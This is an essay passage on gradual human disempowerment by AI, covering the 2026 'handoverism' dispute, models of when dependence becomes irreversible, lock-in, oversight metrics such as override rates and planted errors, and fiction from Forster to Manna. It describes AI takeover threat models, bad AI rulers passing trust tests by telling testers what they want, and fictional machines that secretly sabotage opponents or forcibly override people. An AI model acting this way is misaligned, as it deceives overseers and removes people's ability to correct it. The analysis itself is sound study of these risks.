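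Suppose people start with 99% of all wealth and earn 5% a year, AI systems start with 1% and earn 10%, and both reinvest everything. After about 99 years each side owns half, and the human share goes on shrinking. But by then human wealth has grown about 125-fold. This is relative disempowerment, and people may live very well as long as the law holds and their money still buys land and food. It is harder to say whether the law would hold, since it protects individuals today partly because the people who enforce it need the same protection.

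The moral argument also depends on which AI systems end up in control. If they feel nothing, nobody will enjoy the civilisation they build. If they can suffer, competition might favour those that work hardest over those that live well, much as in Bostrom's whimper. If AI systems are moral patients, that is a reason to treat them well and perhaps to share the world with them, but a weaker reason to give them control, since children become full citizens without gaining the right to rule their parents.

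### When would a benevolent ruler be the better bet?

The scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo opens *Handing over humanity* (2026) with a remark by someone who builds AI at a large laboratory. He expected a superintelligence to rule people permanently. He would have preferred a different outcome, but he thought this one much better than everyone dying.

His reasoning is a comparison between bets. Let a future under human control be worth 1, extinction 0, and rule by a benevolent AI *h*. Suppose that trying to keep control succeeds with probability *q* and otherwise ends in extinction, and that an AI given control proves benevolent with probability *p* and otherwise destroys everything of value. Handing over is then the better bet if

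*p* × *h* > *q*.

Someone who sets *h* at 0.9 and *p* at 0.5 should hand over control only if the chance of keeping it is below 45%. People disagree widely about these numbers. In one online exchange, a writer guessed that a universe run by aliens would be worth 50–90% as much as one under human control, but that one run by AI systems that had taken over would be worth only 10–30%. Someone replied that AI should end up closer to us than aliens would, because it learns from human writing. An AI that people had chosen and examined might also do better than one that seized power.

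Others favour AI rule because they think people govern badly. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that supporters of this view think it would be foolish, and perhaps wrong, to keep control once AI is clearly better at curing diseases and averting disasters. They compare handing over control to giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer. The comparison works where people agree on the aim and can count the failures. But a passenger in a self-driving car still picks the destination, and much of politics is disagreement about which aims to pursue.

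Alexander describes five versions of handover, including "President Claude" and "Night Watchman". Teslo thinks Alexander favours the last, "God", in which people first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

### The dispute of November 2026

Teslo's essay appeared on 11 November. According to Parekh, she estimated that 30–40% of the AI safety community outside the laboratories holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside the laboratories. She based this on conversations in and around the laboratories during her first weeks in San Francisco, so it is an informed impression rather than a survey. The estimate also includes people who are resigned to handover, such as Teslo's own builder, who would have preferred something else. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed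 AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites it as the share that supports handover, which is a stronger claim.

Resignation may be the more common attitude. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, gave a lecture at Harvard in October on what he called the "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people share this view because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball urged his audience to reject the consensus, and later published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), stressing that the views were his own.

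On 25 November, Mills reported for the news site Axios that there was a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited people familiar with internal discussions. She also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. In February he said that society would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay he sketched a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people. An old company slide, revealed in litigation, described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mills also quoted Amodei as saying that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions.

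Leaders of two rival companies had already spoken up for human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

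Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks letting it drive a car or design a cancer drug from start to finish is clearly desirable in many cases. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, adds that he was open to slowing or stopping some uses, such as AI developing more powerful AI by itself.

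Most of the February remark fits this distinction, since it was about particular safety decisions. The sketch of an economy comes closer to government, though Amodei offered it as one possibility. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his post did not address those earlier remarks. Mowshowitz, who does not admire the company's plans, found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The worst he could find was the slide, which he doubted had gone through full corporate approval. Williams remains unconvinced, partly because other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Axios stood by its report, which was mainly about what some employees believe and can be true even if Amodei disagrees with them.

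Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed. OpenAI made a more definite proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, where Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

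By the end of the month, every company leader in the dispute had rejected handover. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that this settles little because none of them has a workable alternative, a position he sums up as "The Plan is No Plan". Except for not building superintelligence at all, he writes, every alternative he knows of is either worse than handover or too unstable to last.

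His example is a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants to keep people in control by monitoring AI and keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. Mowshowitz thought it an excellent post of its kind. But the proposal needs a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. OpenAI's limits would need something similar. Still, the lack of a plan in 2026 is weak evidence that none exists. A cap strict enough to rule out superintelligence would also be the one option Mowshowitz accepts.

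### What people could lose under a good ruler

Amodei himself gave one of the clearest objections to handover. He argued that even if an autocracy made decisions more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. Suppose two countries have identical laws, incomes and life expectancy, but in the first the citizens debated and passed the laws and can repeal them, while in the second a perfectly wise AI issued them. Anyone who thinks the first country is better off values self-determination in itself, while someone who sees no difference can still object to handover, but only because the AI might turn out badly.

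A small example in Zhou (2026), *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, supports the same point. A friend of Zhou's asked Claude to improve a computer-assisted speedrun of *Pokémon Blue*, a game the friend had never speedrun, and had a world record after a couple of days. The record is real, but it is hard to say what the friend achieved.

Teslo also asks where most of humanity would give its consent, one of the objections reported in EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026). A vote might provide some consent, but people not yet born can't take part, and a permanent transfer of control would bind them too. Constitutions also bind later generations, but they can usually be amended.

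Her other worry is that people who had given up oversight could not know whether the AI was still using its power in their interests. They would have to decide whether to trust it before handing over control. Suppose half of all candidate AI systems are benevolent. If every benevolent one passes a test, along with a fifth of the others, one in six of those that pass is a bad ruler. If the bad ones can work out what the testers want to see, they all pass, and the chance of a bad ruler returns to half. People can't fully check human rulers either, but human rulers die, and their subjects have often removed them sooner.

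### What the public wants

The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 people, chosen to represent American adults, about futures that AI companies describe as success. In *Building an unpopular world* (2026), Teslo summarises the answers in these terms:

| Position | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans making all major decisions | 68% |
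| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all | 45% |

These are paraphrases, and the exact wording of such questions can change the answers considerably. None of the paraphrased questions compares AI rule with extinction, as Teslo's builder did. Someone could reject a world run by AI and still prefer it to dying. Even so, the results are strong evidence that most Americans would not consent to a handover today. They are weaker evidence about slow erosion, because a person can want humans to make all major decisions while leaving thousands of minor ones to AI.

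### Do many small delegations add up to a choice?

The council in the invented city was free to refuse each step, but nobody ever decided to hand over control, so "handover" is the wrong word for what happened. One guest on Wiblin's podcast expects individuals to give up control in much the same way, leaving more and more of their own decisions to AI systems that act as confidants and advise them how to vote.

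People choose an outcome only if they know roughly what it is and can refuse it. The city's first council could easily have refused but had no idea where the purchases were leading, while the last council knew exactly what it was voting for but could hardly refuse. Neither chose the outcome the way people would choose a handover by referendum.

This standard may be too strict, since nobody voted to depend on electricity and few people think that makes the power grid illegitimate. But people who depend on the grid still decide what the power is for, while the city gave up decisions about purposes, such as how to divide money between parks and housing.

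Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is hard to apply here. The city's system only did tasks (forecasting, drafting and moving money) and stayed formally subject to an elected council. An official could have approved each step by Amodei's standard and still ended up with an AI that governed. Every step was voluntary, but that doesn't help, because in the game with two rival companies both hand over control willingly and both end up worse off. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" similarly observed during the dispute that an organisation ends up giving more of itself to AI, whatever its original goal.

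Small delegations would be closer to a choice if people regularly voted on how much control they had handed over in total and were still able to say no. Apollo Research wants governments to require reports on how much of their own work AI companies have automated, which would help people vote on the total. Keeping the ability to say no costs money every year. The city would have had to pay a few analysts to write a budget that nobody used.

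## Where irreversibility lies when no event marks it

The invented city could have dropped its AI system in the first year with only a few awkward weeks, but by the fifteenth year the disruption would have been too great. No purchase or vote took the choice away, so it is hard to say when the city lost it. Christiano thought there might be no discrete point at which people agree that things have gone wrong, but there could still be a point after which it is too late to fix them.

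### The date that matters for planning

In *The date of AI Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argued that people who forecast AI should ask when those working to reduce the risk will no longer be able to reduce it much. That could be years before AI systems have firm political control of the world, which is the date forecasters often ask about. He was thinking of career plans, such as whether to spend six years on a doctorate when the work might be finished too late to help.

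In one of his examples, a superhuman AI agent is still confined to its developer's computers. Nobody knows how to align it, rivals will soon build their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. AI may then take years to conquer the world, but the outcome is settled. In another, companies have built many weak and narrow systems into the economy. These earn so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow AI down or keep it out of positions of power. In a third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but political factions have used it so heavily that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously.

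The economy example is the closest to slow erosion. In it, a political movement that might have succeeded while the opposition was weak starts too late and fails, although no AI has seized anything.

Kokotajlo supports this by citing Ord, who dates a climate catastrophe to its point of no return and advises people to focus on "the time when you can do something about it". Kokotajlo ends with the caveat, important for slow erosion, that influence might fade over several years and might already have begun to fade.

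### The ball and the net

A reviewer objected that Kokotajlo had treated the point of no return as a feature of the world, when it is a feature of somebody's plans. Suppose someone drops a 1 kg ball and we want to catch it in a net before it hits the ground. How long we have depends on the net. The ball gains 9.8 metres per second of speed every second, so a net that can hold it at up to 19.6 metres per second gives us two seconds, and a stronger net gives us longer. We therefore can't use the deadline to decide how strong a net to buy.

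Kokotajlo agreed with most of this but did not think he had made the mistake. His post had defined the point relative to a "we", a group with some influence today that might later have much less. Influence the group had already lost did not count, which answered the reviewer's suggestion that a pessimist should place most of the loss in the past, perhaps in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener failed to drop everything and work on alignment.

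The reviewer still objected that real influence is so complicated that it would be surprising if anyone could identify a moment when everything went wrong. In the reviewer's view, gradual loss was the underlying reality, and Kokotajlo had treated it as an afterthought. Another reader defended the post as a simplified model that stops people from planning as if they had until the last day. This reader also noted that if what people "could" do is defined broadly enough, there is no point of no return, since somebody could always type the code for a safe superintelligence.

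The reviewer is right that the point depends on who is trying to stop what, and with which tools, but it is still real. A particular city has a certain number of analysts and a certain budget, so its net has a definite strength even if nobody has measured it.

### Two curves that cross

Suppose a society's capacity to take work back from AI starts at 100, in units that combine skilled people, spare money and political support. It falls by 10% a year as people retire or get out of practice. Taking the work back would cost 40 in the same units at first, and the cost rises by 8% a year as more activities come to depend on AI. The curves cross when

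100 × 0.9^t = 40 × 1.08^t,

which is the same as 1.2^t = 2.5, so t is about 5 years.

| Year | Capacity | Cost of reversal | Capacity of a coalition twice as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 200 |
| 3 | 73 | 50 | 146 |
| 5 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 118 |
| 6 | 53 | 63 | 106 |
| 9 | 39 | 80 | 77 |

Nothing visible happens in year 5. Capacity falls by a tenth, as it did the year before. If the army's systems ignore an order in year 12, as in one of Christiano's stories, people will probably think they lost control then, when they actually lost it in year 5.

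A coalition with twice the capacity has until about year 9. It gains less than four years because the ratio of capacity to cost falls by a sixth every year.

Sahoo proposes a similar boundary, the "reversibility threshold". Beyond it, rebuilding human expertise would be so expensive for so long that no institution would rationally choose it over keeping its existing AI. The threshold depends on how fast AI improves, how deeply institutions have delegated, and at which levels they have lost capacity. Sahoo leaves the question of where it lies for real institutions to further research.

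But delegation doesn't become irreversible just because the curves cross. In year 6 the society has a capacity of 53 and needs 63 to go back. Suppose it stops taking on new dependence, so that it still needs 63, and trains enough people for its capacity to grow by 10% a year. By year 8 its capacity is 64, which is enough to go back. Year 5 is a point of no return only if the society has also lost the ability to change the rates, and that depends on what is driving them.

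### What could stop people from going back

Lost skill is the most familiar obstacle to recovery. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people who rely on AI learn at a rate proportional to the skill they still have. People who are only rusty therefore recover quickly, while those with almost no skill left hardly recover.

A profession that trains its own recruits has the same problem. Suppose the number of people who can write a city budget can grow by at most 20% a year. If the number has dropped from 1,000 to 100, recovery takes about 13 years. It takes about 38 years if only one person is left, and it is impossible if nobody is.

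*The enrichment paradox* acknowledges that evidence supports the model's rates of skill loss but not yet its critical threshold. Professions can also recover in other ways. Around 2000 the United States needed more Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads, but found that it had kept few records and that nearly everyone who had made the material was gone. It successfully relearned the process, which took years and cost tens of millions of dollars. The US Naval Academy dropped lessons in navigating by the stars in the 1990s and brought them back in 2015 with less trouble, because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject.

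In the model, perfectly reliable AI leaves people most vulnerable in the long run, because they never have to practise. The suggested remedy is regular drills in which people do the work themselves.

People may keep their skills but have nothing left to use them on. Los Angeles once had one of the largest electric railway networks in the world, and by 1963 it had closed all of it. In 1990 it opened a new line to Long Beach, mostly along the route of one it had closed in 1961. This was expensive, but it would have been far more expensive if houses had been built on the route. For a city that runs on AI, the equivalent of the old route might be suppliers that still take orders from a person, or accounts that a person can read. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a fallback has to be independent of whatever it replaces. A backup system that uses the same model or data centre may fail along with the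 original.

A country with the skills and alternatives to do without AI may still not dare to give it up while its rivals keep theirs. A verified agreement can remove the disadvantage of going first. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* contrasts this with AI, where nobody has a comparable test for whether a system will turn out to be harmful. Inspectors could count computer chips instead, but that would not show what the chips were doing.

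Agreements can also end. The United States left the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

Each step of delegation may strengthen the people or systems that will oppose going back. The Janissaries, an elite Ottoman infantry corps, became powerful enough to block the sultans' reforms of the army. Selim III trained a new force that might have replaced them, and in 1807 they deposed him. In 1826 Mahmud II abolished the corps after winning over the artillery, the religious authorities and much of the public. His troops killed thousands of Janissaries.

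Selim had evidently passed his point of no return, while Mahmud, nineteen years later and with a stronger coalition, had not reached his. But Mahmud had artillery that the Janissaries did not control. A government that wanted to remove AI from its army would similarly need a source of strength that did not run on AI.

People may also stop wanting to go back. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it for paying customers within days, after users protested. It retired the model the following February, so users' attachment delayed the decision by about six months. A democracy is not supposed to overrule its voters the way OpenAI overruled these users.

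Preferences can change back if people see what they have lost. Dutch cities gave much of their street space to cars in the 1950s and 1960s, when most families wanted a car. In 1971 traffic killed more than 400 children in the Netherlands. Protests over these deaths, and then the oil crisis of 1973, helped turn policy back towards the bicycle. Many of the protesters were old enough to remember quieter streets. If AI had run public affairs for three generations, nobody would remember human government, and people would have to learn about it from history or from a country that had kept it.

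### Lock-in

Most of these obstacles can weaken with time, as rulers die and alliances shift. AI could make some arrangements last much longer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly any intellectual work people can, would make extreme forms of lock-in technically feasible. They argue that it could preserve a detailed set of goals perfectly, and that institutions built on it could pursue those goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

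Human institutions are hard to keep unchanged for even a century because officials retire, reinterpret the rules and sometimes disobey. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the East German security forces let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. A digital system can keep many exact copies of its instructions and correct any copy that changes. If such systems had policed Leipzig under orders to stop the march, the marchers could not have counted on being let through.

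*What is lock in* compares definitions that differ on what has to stay fixed. Riedel's definition is about a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. If that decision-maker is an AI with stable values, those values are locked in. This suits a takeover story better than slow erosion, in which many firms, agencies and AI systems compete and their goals keep changing. A broader definition counts any property of the world as locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. "People are not in control" could be such a property even if no single system stayed in charge for long.

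Finnveden and colleagues claim that such an institution is feasible, which does not show that anyone will build one. If somebody did, little inside the system could undo it, though a rival power or a natural disaster might. The best chance to prevent it would be at the start, by making every grant of authority expire unless people renew it, though even that would fail if they came to renew the grants automatically.

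### When disempowerment counts as permanent

Several of the historical losses above turned out to be reversible, so a definition of permanent disempowerment needs more than a loss of influence. Sienicki and Sienicki also require that people permanently lack any realistic means of regaining it. To have influence, people must be able to shape the important goals, challenge decisions and change the rules under which AI operates, but they need not supervise every action.

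The definition comes with two quantities. H(t) is the influence people have at time t, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. Q is a probability. If F is some hazardous process, such as widespread delegation, and E is the permanent loss of influence, then

Q = P(not E | F).

Either H or Q can be high while the other is low. The invented city in year 15 has a low H, but its Q is high as long as other cities can send help. A country whose people still make most decisions might have a high H but a low Q, because it is about to close the last institutions that could take back the decisions its people no longer make.

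An analyst can estimate Q for gradual delegation by putting a probability on each step in Sienicki and Sienicki's pathway. Suppose people have already transferred consequential authority to AI. If the chance that human influence then erodes is 50%, the chance that the means of restoring it then disappear is 40%, and the chance that those means never return is 50%, the probability of permanent disempowerment by this route is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. If there is no other route, Q is 0.9. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why an analyst can infer fairly little about whether disempowerment will become permanent from evidence of delegation alone.

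A loss that has lasted a long time is not necessarily permanent. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up the last of Poland in 1795, and no fully independent Polish state existed again until 1918. An observer in 1900 could have pointed to 105 years without recovery, yet all three empires later collapsed. AI systems might break down too, but people might by then lack the skills to take over, whereas in 1918 there were still Poles who knew how to run ministries and command troops. Someone who claims that a loss of influence to AI would be permanent has to explain why no chance to regain it would come, or why people would be unable to use it.

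Much depends on the word "realistic", but Sienicki and Sienicki offer no scale for it. Whether a means of restoration is realistic depends on who would use it and how much they would sacrifice, which is the same problem as with the net. They also don't specify how influence should be shared. If a thousand owners of AI companies could still change everything but nobody else had any influence, H might be high for humanity as a whole and close to 0 for nearly every individual.

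### Living with a blurred boundary

Nobody could measure the quantities in the crossing-curves example precisely. If the effort needed for reversal might start anywhere from 20 to 80, the curves could cross anytime from about year 1 to about year 9. The units are also vague, since there is no exact rate at which political support makes up for missing accountants.

A vague boundary can still separate two very different conditions. No single minute turns day into night, but noon is easy to tell from midnight. In year 15 of the example, the society has a capacity of 21, and going back would take 63 even on the lowest estimate.

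Planning doesn't require an exact date. If the crossing is equally likely to come at any time between year 1.2 and year 8.8, each year of delay within that period adds about 13 percentage points to the chance that it is already too late. A government can weigh that added risk against the benefits of waiting a year, which are more knowledge and possibly a better net. This approach is consistent with both the reviewer's view that influence is lost continuously and Kokotajlo's warning that the time for action ends before the visible disaster.

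The vagueness about when the decline becomes irreversible does more harm in politics, because each of the city's councils could honestly, and probably correctly, say that its own decision was too small to make the difference.

### What to measure instead

If no event will mark the boundary, institutions could set warning thresholds in advance. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026), a theoretical framework, suggests tracking the share of actions that AI initiates and how often people override them. A bank could check whether a transaction becomes impossible to undo before anyone has properly reviewed it. An army could ask whether AI has changed the pace of decisions and the range of options so much that human review is a formality.

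A falling override rate is easy to misread, because it can mean either that an AI system has improved or that its reviewers are catching fewer of its errors. Suppose the system gets 5% of its decisions wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so they override 4% of decisions. A few years later they override only 0.8%. The system may now be wrong 1% of the time, with reviewers still catching 80% of its errors, or it may still be wrong 5% of the time, with reviewers catching only 16%. To find out which, an institution could plant errors and count how many the reviewers notice. Airports already test baggage screeners this way by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags.

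The number of appeals can be misleading too. Sahoo warns of "legitimacy laundering", in which an institution sets up a formal channel for objections, appears to take them seriously, and uses the trust this earns to delegate more. A better measure would be how often an objection changes a decision the institution wanted to keep.

Sienicki and Sienicki list six things that affect whether people can intervene in an AI-run process:

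- whether they can locate it;
- whether they can see what it is doing;
- whether somebody has the authority to stop it;
- whether they can isolate its parts;
- how much depends on it;
- whether they have an independent fallback.

They don't combine these into a score, but a drill would test most of them at once. The city could run its parks department without AI for a month every year and record how long decisions took, what the month cost and how many people knew what to do. This would give it rough estimates of both curves. A month in one department would make going back look easier than it is, because every other department and supplier would still be using AI. And if officials' careers depended on the results, the drill would become one more proxy, and staff might learn to pass it without being able to run the city.

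The alarm also has to come early enough to act on. If a society needs two years to organise a response, the alarm in the crossing-curves example must sound in year 3, when capacity still exceeds the cost of reversal by about 45%. Officials would then have to start spending heavily on reversal while waiting still looked safe.

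## Machine dependence in fiction, from "The Machine Stops" to WALL-E

A story in which people come to depend on machines by small steps has no obvious scene in which things go wrong. This makes it hard to hold readers, much as it is hard to get officials to pay for a way back from dependence on AI while everything still works. Five well-known works published between 1909 and 2008 try to tell such a story. Because fiction writers can leave out a decisive event, these works offer some evidence about whether a slow loss can hold an audience without one.

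The argument behind them appears earlier in "The Book of the Machines", part of Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). Butler invents a scholar who thinks that machines are evolving and will one day rule. He argues that they gain power gradually, not through any single invention. People adopt each machine because it is useful, come to need it, and end up spending their lives tending it, so that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". By then they can't stop. The scholar reckons that people left without so much as a knife or a rag of clothing would be extinct in six weeks. Another scholar answers that machines are only extra limbs, but he loses the argument. Even this early case for gradual dependence is part of a story with a revolt, in which the Erewhonians fight a civil war and then destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years. Alan Turing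 cited *Erewhon* in a 1951 talk in which he said he expected machines to take control at some stage.

### Forster's failing Machine

E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) begins long after people have taken most of the steps toward depending on machines. They live alone in identical underground rooms, where buttons bring food, music, beds and company. Vashti, the main character, knows several thousand people but almost never meets one in person. Her son Kuno thinks people have begun to worship the Machine that runs all this. He climbs an old ventilation shaft to see the surface for himself, and the Machine's repair apparatus, a swarm of long white worms, drags him back.

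People become still more dependent on the Machine in the years after Kuno's climb, when the authorities abolish the respirators that let people survive outside. Hardly anyone minds, because advanced thinkers consider going outside vulgar. Some lecturers complain, but they stop when they find they can put together a lecture on the sea from other lectures. Nobody profits from the change. The narrator says that the Central Committee only announces such developments and causes them no more than kings caused wars. The airships keep flying nearly empty because stopping them would be more trouble than keeping them running.

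The characters in "The Machine Stops" notice most of the Machine's faults and then get used to them. When a gasping sigh begins to interrupt Vashti's music, she complains to one committee, which promises to forward her complaint to another, and eventually she hears the sigh as part of the tune. Other people come to accept stinking bath water and bad rhymes from the poetry machine. They protest seriously only when beds fail to appear all over the world, because they can't get used to going without sleep. The narrator dates the collapse of humanity from that day, though the Machine keeps partly working until communications fail and people die in the dark.

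None of the other four works shows slow loss in such detail. Forster also includes a point of no return that nobody recognises. In the final panic, people in the tunnels shout for the respirators they had given up years before without resistance. Nobody can repair the Machine either, because each worker understands only one small part of it and the people who understood the whole are dead. Editor Eric's *The Machine Stops*, a review on a personal website, says that Forster never explains how society got to this point or why the Machine fails. Forster does leave out the engineering, but the ignorance of the Machine's keepers is a good explanation.

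Kuno comes close to the thesis of Kulveit and colleagues when he tells his mother that people are now only corpuscles in the Machine's blood, and that "if it could work without us, it would let us die". But the Machine can't work without people, so it breaks down when they no longer understand it. An AI economy that could maintain itself might never show such an obvious sign of trouble.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed to "The Machine Stops" as an early warning about handing the running of civilisation to machines. Forster had a narrower target, and later called the story a reaction to one of the early heavens of H. G. Wells, who had imagined well-run technological utopias.

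### Two stories about machines that mean well

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" appeared in the July 1947 issue of Astounding Science Fiction. Underhill sells clumsy household robots in a small town. Walking home one day, he finds a new building staffed by sleek black "humanoids", whose motto is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". One gives him a booklet of before-and-after pictures, in which a woman stoops over a stove and then relaxes while a humanoid kneels to serve her. The humanoid offers his wife a free trial with no down payment and politely tells him it is time to discuss liquidating his business.

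Everyone except Underhill gains at first. The humanoids want no money, and they soon replace the town's police officers and bank tellers. Then people find that the humanoids won't let them take any risk of hurting themselves. The humanoids take away those who resist and operate on their brains to make them happy. Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to be the humanoids' inventor, and the two men try to destroy their home base with a beam weapon but fail. Sledge comes back from surgery cheerful, with no memory of his earlier life, and Underhill sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

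The events of Williamson's story happen far too quickly to count as slow erosion, but nobody invades the town, and its people accept a free service that is better than the one they had. Williamson said the feeling behind the story came from his infancy on a remote ranch in Mexico, where his frightened mother kept him too long in a crib his father had built. In McCaffery (1991), *An Interview with Jack Williamson*, he recalls feeling overprotected by people he couldn't hate because he loved them.

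Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" followed in the same magazine in 1950. It is set in 2052, when four supercomputers called the Machines manage the economies of the world's four regions. Almost everyone is better off. But Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, has noticed small errors, such as a steel surplus and a canal behind schedule. He suspects that opponents of the Machines are disobeying instructions in order to discredit them, and wants to suppress their movement.

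The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells Byerley that the errors are deliberate. Each one slightly damages somebody who opposes the Machines. The Machines have concluded that humanity will come to harm without them, so they protect their own position and keep this secret because knowing it would upset people. Byerley is horrified. Calvin replies that people never controlled their future anyway, because they were always at the mercy of economic and natural forces they didn't understand. The story ends there, with no breakdown, revolt or escape. The reader keeps going to find out why the errors are happening, and the climax is a conversation in which two people come to understand a change that has already happened.

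Calvin's attitude is close to the handoverism of 2026, except that nobody in Asimov's world agreed to the transfer. The Machines also act on purpose, so the story could equally be called a takeover that goes unnoticed because the Machines are so considerate.

### The headset in "Manna"

Marshall Brain's *Manna* (2003) shows the steps toward machine dependence that Forster leaves out. The narrator, Jacob, is 15 and works at a Burger-G restaurant in North Carolina. In 2010 the chain installs a program called Manna on a PC in a back corner. Manna uses the cash registers to predict when the bins will fill up and the toilets will need cleaning, then gives each employee step-by-step instructions through a headset. Manna tells an employee cleaning the toilets to put out the "wet floor" cone. The employee does so, says "OK", and hears the next instruction. Manna sends another employee to check the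 result.

Nearly everybody benefits. Customers get clean toilets and the right food. Jacob finds the voice creepy for about a day, then finds the job easier, because Manna never shouts and will play him music. The chain's owners gain most. Burger-G, which has about 1,000 restaurants, saves nearly $100 million a year by dismissing more than 3,000 managers. Better use of the remaining staff saves another $150 million, so Manna is worth about $250,000 a year to each restaurant. Competitors can't ignore savings that large, and within about four years nearly every American business with many minimum-wage workers has Manna or something like it.

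The program also gains powers, each of which looks like an ordinary software update:

- Version 1.0 tells employees what to do.
- Version 2.0 phones and emails to remind them of their shifts, and calls in a replacement if they don't come.
- Version 3.0 can fire them.
- Version 4.0 hires outside contractors and compares each worker's speed with the industry average.

The greatest harm comes when Manna systems at different firms exchange records on workers, so someone dismissed for lateness by one company can't get a job at another. Workers then effectively can't refuse a request to come in and "help" within ten minutes. Wages stay at the legal minimum because a worker's only alternative is no wage. The systems also do business with one another, much like the companies in Critch's later production web. One restaurant's Manna can collect bids for repainting its parking lot, check references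 and book a contractor in under ten seconds.

Jacob's father objects the first time he sees the headset. He tells Jacob that he has become part of a robot and asks what will happen if this spreads. Jacob doesn't know, and he has two minutes of his break left. The exchange works well because the father is right, but Jacob's indifference is still reasonable when Manna is only a slightly odd way to run a burger restaurant.

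A real burger chain has since begun testing a similar system. *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (Durbin, 2026) reports that the devices can recite recipes, warn managers when supplies run low and track how friendly employees are to customers. Managers still receive the warnings in that test, whereas Manna replaces the managers.

### The welfare housing and the way out

Brain does use sudden events to speed up automation. Two pilots who are secretly terrorists crash airliners and kill nearly 50,000 people, so airlines get rid of human pilots, including Jacob's father. Later a cheap chip gives robots good eyesight, and they replace the workers Manna used to direct. Jacob lasts longer than most because he has become a teacher and then an administrator, but one Friday Manna dismisses him as well. Two robots ask whether he has any other means of support, and when he says he has none,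 they put him on a bus.

The bus takes Jacob to a windowless brown cube, 417 feet on each side, built of a cheap material called terrafoam. It has rooms for 76,800 people on welfare, and the government is doubling that number by adding bunks. The food is good and the robots are considerate. If Jacob walks too far, the robots warn him of a danger ahead, on one occasion a rabid dog. They tell him to turn round for his own safety. If he refuses, they inject him and he wakes up in his room.

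Brain explains why nobody revolts. Cameras and microphones cover nearly all public space, and the government jails anybody who discusses a protest. Elections continue, but only candidates backed by the rich appear on the ballot. Jacob's roommate, Burt, adds that Jacob never thought about the billions of people living in poverty when he was a child with a swimming pool, so he can hardly expect the people who now own the robots to think about him.

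These owners are firmly in charge, so the American half of *Manna* is about a few people gaining control of everything rather than humanity as a whole losing it. Davidson expects such a concentration of power if AI stays obedient.

Then two women arrive and tell Jacob that he can leave that day. Years earlier his father had bought him two shares in a company founded to build a different society in Australia. The company sold a billion shares at $1,000 each and spent the money on land, mines and robot factories. Robots there make everything, and each resident gets the same 1,000 credits a week. Jacob uses the second share to bring Burt with him. The shares were cheap when the family still had a pilot's salary, but hardly anyone in terrafoam could buy one now.

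Brain intends the Australian society as the hopeful alternative, and on the book's contents page he contrasts the two societies as outcomes, one full of hope and the other of misery. In a review, the philosopher Karl Widerquist calls the novel essentially a thought experiment and says it makes a case for a basic income and a society beyond work.

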